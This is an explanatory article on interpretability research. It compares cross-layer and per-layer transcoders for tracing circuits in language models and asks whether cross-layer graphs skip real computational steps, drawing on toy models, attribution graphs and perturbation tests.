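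The main reason is the amount of compute that training requires. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT has 32,768 features at each of 36 layers. These features need 23 million vectors, almost ten times as many as PLTs with the same number of features would need. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, the width of Qwen3-8B's residual stream, so the CLT has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Qwen3-8B itself. The researchers cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds on 128 GPUs by skipping inactive features, but compute requirements still kept them from training a larger CLT.

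Universities can train smaller CLTs. *CLT-Forge* trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations during that run from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

Someone with less hardware can train PLTs one layer at a time. Training a CLT requires enough memory to hold all its decoders at once, plus the optimizer state, which takes up even more space. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a CLT trained on only two layers of a chess model, partly because of limited computing power.

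Availability also matters because most people who trace circuits use transcoders someone else trained. Hanna and colleagues built the circuit-tracer library through Anthropic's fellows program. It launched with PLTs, including ones Google DeepMind had already released for Gemma 2, and gained support for CLTs later. The table combines the library's current list with the CLTs from Gemma Scope 2 and from Zhuo and colleagues.

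| Model family | PLTs | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B to 14B | 8B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 270M and 1B |
| GPT-OSS | none listed | 20B |

PLTs therefore offer far more choice to anyone who wants to compare models of different sizes within a family. Using a CLT is less demanding than training one, because the library can leave the decoders on disk and load them only when needed.

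PLTs are also good enough for many questions. Hanna and colleagues demonstrated their library on Gemma 2 2B with one CLT example and one PLT example. With the CLT, they traced how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found features for Texas. Suppressing the Texas features and strengthening features for California changed the most likely answer from Austin to Sacramento. With PLTs, they traced a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport and found separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they suppressed the Spanish features, the model continued in English.

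## Do cross-layer graphs remove repetition, or skip real steps?

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". The PLT graph has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each helping to activate the next. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replace the whole chain.

The CLT graph is easier to read because readers don't have to spot chains of nodes with the same meaning and group them by hand. It is also less fragile because it has fewer links that a missing feature could break.

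But the PLT graph also shows feedback between features, not just repetition. The Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this feedback. Ameisen and colleagues warn that if the original model works this way too, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here, meaning it reproduces the model's activity through different intermediate steps.

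In a small network with a known mechanism, a CLT did skip a real step. Nobody has shown how often this happens in language models, partly because PLTs, the obvious comparison, can also be unfaithful.

### What counts as a separate step

The main case against CLTs is *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026), first posted on the forum LessWrong and later listed by the machine-learning conference ICML. It first distinguishes cross-layer superposition, where the layers don't depend on each other's output, from a multi-step circuit, where one layer writes a feature that a later layer reads and turns into a different feature. If the two layers write in nearly perpendicular directions, they are probably doing different steps.

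The clearest test is to block the earlier layer's output from reaching the later layer. If the behavior persists, the layers were working in parallel, and if it fails, the later layer depended on the intermediate result.

By this standard, the step from Copenhagen to Denmark is separate. The chain of Copenhagen features is harder to classify. The features all represent one concept, but each helps activate the next, so blocking the connection between two layers would probably weaken the rest of the chain. An amplification chain could therefore fail the test even though a reader loses little when a CLT merges it.

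### A toy model with a known mechanism

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer computes

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

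and the second computes

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The sum of e, f, g and h reaches 2 only when both XORs are true, and only then is i equal to 1. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer, and PLTs for comparison, on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, the CLT reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each detect one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detect inputs for which one of the XORs is false.

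For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, the first layer of the original network sets e and g to 1, and the second layer uses those values to set i to 1. In the CLT, a single feature activates on the whole combination and writes e, g and i directly. PLTs can't skip the intermediate step this way, because a first-layer feature can't write to the second layer's output. The second-layer PLT learned to read only e, f, g and h, and it was active only when the expression was true, which matches the original.

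The two explanations make different predictions about interventions. If the second layer can't read e, f, g and h, then i is ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, and the network no longer works. The CLT's circuit has no path through those values, so it predicts that i won't change.

One reader wanted to see the CLT give wrong outputs on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions in new situations. If a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 3 and i = 2, although c and d are equal, and a lookup table fitted to 16 inputs has no obvious reason to do the same. Lange found the proposed test interesting but argued that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. For example, two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, one using repeated addition and the other long multiplication.

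The network's small size is a more serious limitation. A lookup table is practical with four inputs, but it grows quickly. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the table would need 1,024 features for the true combinations alone, while a two-step circuit would need only 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in larger problems. The toy model proves that a CLT can skip a step without losing accuracy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

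### Why training can reward the shortcut

A CLT's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse activity, but not using the same steps as the model. Lange and colleagues argue that this favors shortcuts because having an active feature write to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, whereas activating another feature at a later layer adds much more.

The sparsity penalty uses the norm of a feature's joined decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of n layers, that norm is √n. If n separate features each write one of those vectors, their norms add up to n. With nine layers and equal activations, the penalty is 3 for the single feature and 9 in total for the nine separate features.

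These figures apply to weakly active features. For strongly active ones, tanh saturates, which makes the difference in penalty even larger, at about λ for one feature and 9λ for nine. A method that fixes the number of active features doesn't penalize extra decoders.

The discount also favors CLTs that merge real repetition. The objective doesn't distinguish between a feature that replaces seven copies of the same feature and one that bypasses six layers of computation.

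The most direct remedy Lange and colleagues propose is to take the norm of each decoder vector separately and add them up, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is 9 whether one feature does it or nine do. Hansen, a reader who has trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, had tried this and seen little difference in how L0 was spread across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder norms, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

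This is one informal report, but it suggests that the √n discount isn't the main reason for the uneven spread. The sparsity penalty as a whole could still be the reason, because even with separate norms, the tanh ceiling would give a strongly active feature most of the discount.

### Do language-model CLTs rely too much on early layers?

If CLTs bypass later steps, their activity should shift toward the early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer and a target of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers at every layer. They also trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, so joint training doesn't explain the difference.

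They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and calculated how much of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from features up to each layer. This share rose steadily with depth for PLTs, whereas nearly all of the contribution came from layers 0 and 1 for a CLT. The prompts were a mixture of memorized text, handwritten examples and sentences from the internet. There were 60 prompts according to the description of the method, but 45 according to the results caption. The CLT came from Hanna and Piotrowski and the PLTs from Google DeepMind, so differences in training could account for part of the gap.

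Merging repetition would also shift activity toward early layers. The PLT graph includes the Copenhagen features at every layer in the chain, while the CLT graph includes them once, at layer 1, and attributes everything they write later to that layer. The direction of the shift therefore can't show whether the CLT merges repetition or skips real steps. The size of the shift on Gemma is more suspicious, because repetition could explain all of it only if almost every feature that matters to the prediction arose in the first two layers.

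The pattern is different in the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B, which learned how to spread its active features across the layers. It averaged 14.4 active features at layer 16 of 36, the most of any layer, and fewer than one at the last layer. From layer 5 to layer 27, the number of active features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct.

The early layers got more features than their low error would suggest, including 13.8 at layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the extra decoders that Lange and colleagues describe, which let a feature write to more layers without adding to the count of active features. But a second CLT, trained with JumpReLU and a sparsity penalty, also had the most features at layer 16. Training a CLT therefore doesn't always concentrate features heavily in the first layer, though the sparse final layers show that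 earlier features produce much of those layers' output.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured what fraction of its squared decoder norm goes to later layers, and how closely its encoder matches a neuron in the layer it reads from. Features that wrote more to later layers tended to resemble individual neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, cross-layer superposition could produce a similar correlation, because if several layers share one step, its feature might not match any single neuron in the first of those layers.

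### Two explanations of the MIT license

The choice of transcoder can change the whole explanation of a behavior. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software license after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The model has memorized the text and predicts "sell" with near certainty.

The PLT graph contains two important groups of late features. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. In this graph, the model appears to use its general knowledge of grammar even for memorized text, while a small memorized component supplies the particular word. The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell", and one that is active on the commas in this list. But these connect mainly to features at layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. The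 researchers found no counterpart to the general verb features, so the computation in the CLT graph looks like pure lookup.

They then tested the verb features on other text. The features were active where expected on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing the features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented license with a similar list, suppressing them shifted the model toward words such as "publishing" and "printing".

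This is good evidence that the verb features represent something general, and that the CLT graph leaves it out. The evidence that the model uses them as an intermediate step is weaker. The steered features are at layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, so they can affect the next word directly, and steering toward participles would produce participles whether or not the model normally relies on these features to produce them.

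Lange and colleagues accept that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The model might really look up the license, in which case the PLTs have added a step that doesn't exist. One reader thought the example might show only that this CLT had missed a particular feature. Lange replied that this was the point, because training with a sparsity penalty favors CLTs that miss features in the middle layers. But he also said that CLTs fail on memorized sequences for reasons the group couldn't yet explain. The license may therefore be an unusually bad case for a CLT, and a poor basis for estimating how often CLTs skip steps elsewhere.

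### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

A PLT can also take a shortcut within its own layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a new feature that responded to this whole example and produced the entire output. It had memorized the repeated example, whereas the original network handles each position separately.

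The incentive resembles the one in the XOR network. One memorized feature replaces three general ones, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Memorization required both repeated data and pressure toward sparsity. Olah presents the results as very preliminary.

He also points out that such errors are limited, because each transcoder has to predict the output of a real layer after only one nonlinear step, which leaves little room for a different algorithm. The limit is looser for a CLT, because its layer-1 features can help predict the output of layer 12 without using anything the model computed in between. A PLT can't move computation to an earlier layer in this way, though it can still misrepresent how a layer computes its output.

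Measurements on language models suggest that the problem also occurs outside toy examples. One way to check a transcoder is to compare its Jacobian with that of the MLP layer. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) made this comparison on 18L, the model from Anthropic's main comparison. Transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially less well than an alternative design at the same L0, and the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew.

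For Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a PLT and the MLP layer it replaces, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copy single neurons. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05, and most of them didn't reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

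Olah notes that superposition probably adds detail to the true Jacobian that a good explanation should leave out, so a perfect score isn't the right target. But 0.3 is too low to treat a PLT graph as the correct answer when judging a CLT, so when the two disagree, as they do on the MIT license, either could be wrong.

### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues compared both designs directly with the original model. They disturbed the activity of 18L at one token position, made the same change in the local replacement model, and measured how similar the effects were at each later layer. The disturbances were random directions, feature encoder vectors, or the results of changing a feature at an earlier layer. They consider the last kind the closest to the model's normal activity. They kept attention patterns fixed in both models.

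One layer after the disturbance, its effects in the largest CLT's replacement model and in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8. This similarity fell steadily over later layers. PLTs had broadly comparable cosine similarities. Their normalized error was lower after one layer, but in the largest PLTs, errors built up slightly faster after several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLTs may have an advantage over longer distances because their paths pass through fewer features.

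These results are evidence against the idea that CLTs are much less faithful than PLTs overall. In the XOR network, a change to e between the two layers would affect i in the original but not in the CLT. If 18L's CLT had many shortcuts like that, its responses to disturbances should have been clearly less accurate than the PLTs'. The PLTs' lower error after one layer fits the view that they follow individual steps more closely, though the difference may have other causes. The scores are also averages, so a CLT could skip a few important steps completely without changing them much.

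Anthropic's other interventions are less useful for finding skipped steps. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the CLT graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. But to remove a CLT feature, the researchers calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance and hold a range of layers at those values. This avoids counting an effect twice when one layer's output helps to cause the next, but it also overwrites at least part of the model's own response within that range, where a skipped step might be.

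### Other proposed remedies

Besides separate norms, Lange and colleagues suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. The limit would prevent long jumps, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers. Repetition across more than five layers would also be split among several features.

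They also consider penalizing large differences in L0 between layers, although this could cause a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. A third idea is to reward features whose activity follows that of real neurons. They hadn't systematically tested any of these changes.

Olah tried a different approach, adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{TC} \rVert_F^2$$

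Comparing the full matrices would take a great deal of compute, but training can estimate the difference with much less by checking how both layers respond to random directions. In the absolute-value network, the penalty removed the memorized feature, though some general features remained slightly distorted. Because the shortcuts in a CLT run between layers, the penalty would have to compare how later MLP outputs respond when an earlier layer's output changes, as well as matching each layer separately.
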